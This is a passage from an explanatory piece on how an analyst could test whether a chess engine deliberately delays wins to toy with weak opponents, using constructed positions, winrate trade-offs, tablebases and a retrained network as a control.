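| Quick quiet move | 25 | 40 | 5 |
| Slow check or capture | 25 | 10 | 45 |
| Slow quiet move | 25 | 40 | 45 |

An engine with a habit of playing quiet moves would choose them even when they won quickly, while an engine that preferred delay would also play checks and captures if they led to a slow win. Ordinary games rarely offer equal numbers of quiet moves that win quickly, quiet moves that win slowly, and checks or captures that do each, so the analyst would probably have to construct the positions.

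### Does the engine pay for delay?

A stronger test is whether the engine gives up some of its winning chances to make the game longer. The analyst could set up positions that have both a quick win and a slightly less certain slow one, then find the largest loss of winrate at which the engine still plays the slow one.

A policy habit can also lower winrate, but the loss should shrink as the search gets longer. The table uses the earlier example, in which c is 2 and the policy network favours the slow win by 0.50. It shows the largest loss of winrate at which the engine would still play the slow win, with and without an added preference of 0.01 for delay.

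| Passes | Habit only | Habit and preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

After a million passes, the preference for delay accounts for nearly all the remaining loss. A persistent error in the value network could look the same, so the analyst should also include positions where the quick win is slightly less certain. An engine that prefers delay should give up winrate for a quicker win much less often than one that makes random errors.

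The analyst can't rely on the engine's own winrate for this test. If a preference for delay had affected the value network, the network would give slow wins a higher winrate, and the engine would seem to give up nothing. A tablebase avoids this problem by showing which moves win, but it doesn't show how likely the engine is to spoil the win afterward. To measure that, the analyst would have to play out about 4,000 games from each position to distinguish a 99% chance of winning from a 98.5% chance with reasonable confidence.

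### Does the opponent make a difference?

If an engine is mocking weak players, it should delay the win more against them than against strong ones. To test this, an analyst has to compare how the engine plays the same positions against both, because games against strong and weak opponents reach different positions.

Comparing two versions of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied could help test whether an engine plays differently against a weak opponent. The network originally received recent positions as well as the current one, so it could pick up signs of a weak opponent from recent moves. They retrained it to use only the current position, which removed that information.

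An analyst could give the original version the same 100 positions twice, once with a history in which the opponent had just blundered and once with a history in which the opponent had played well. If 70% of the choices are normally slow and the two sets of choices are independent, the difference in the number of slow moves would have a standard deviation of 6.5, so a gap of fewer than about 13 could easily be chance. If the gap were larger, the retrained version could be used as a control, because it should choose the same moves whatever the history.

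Even a clear difference could have an innocent explanation. An engine that recognised a weak opponent might, like the Leela networks trained for odds games, choose slow moves because that opponent would probably answer them badly. Regan calls such a move a "good gamble", a concept from his colleague Tamal Biswas. The analyst would have to check whether the slow moves improved the engine's results against that opponent, and toying would be a good explanation only if they didn't.

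An engine that delayed its wins equally against everyone could still be toying by the definition used here, if it chose slow wins because they were slow. But it would be odd to call this mockery, since the engine would treat a beginner the same way as a copy of itself.
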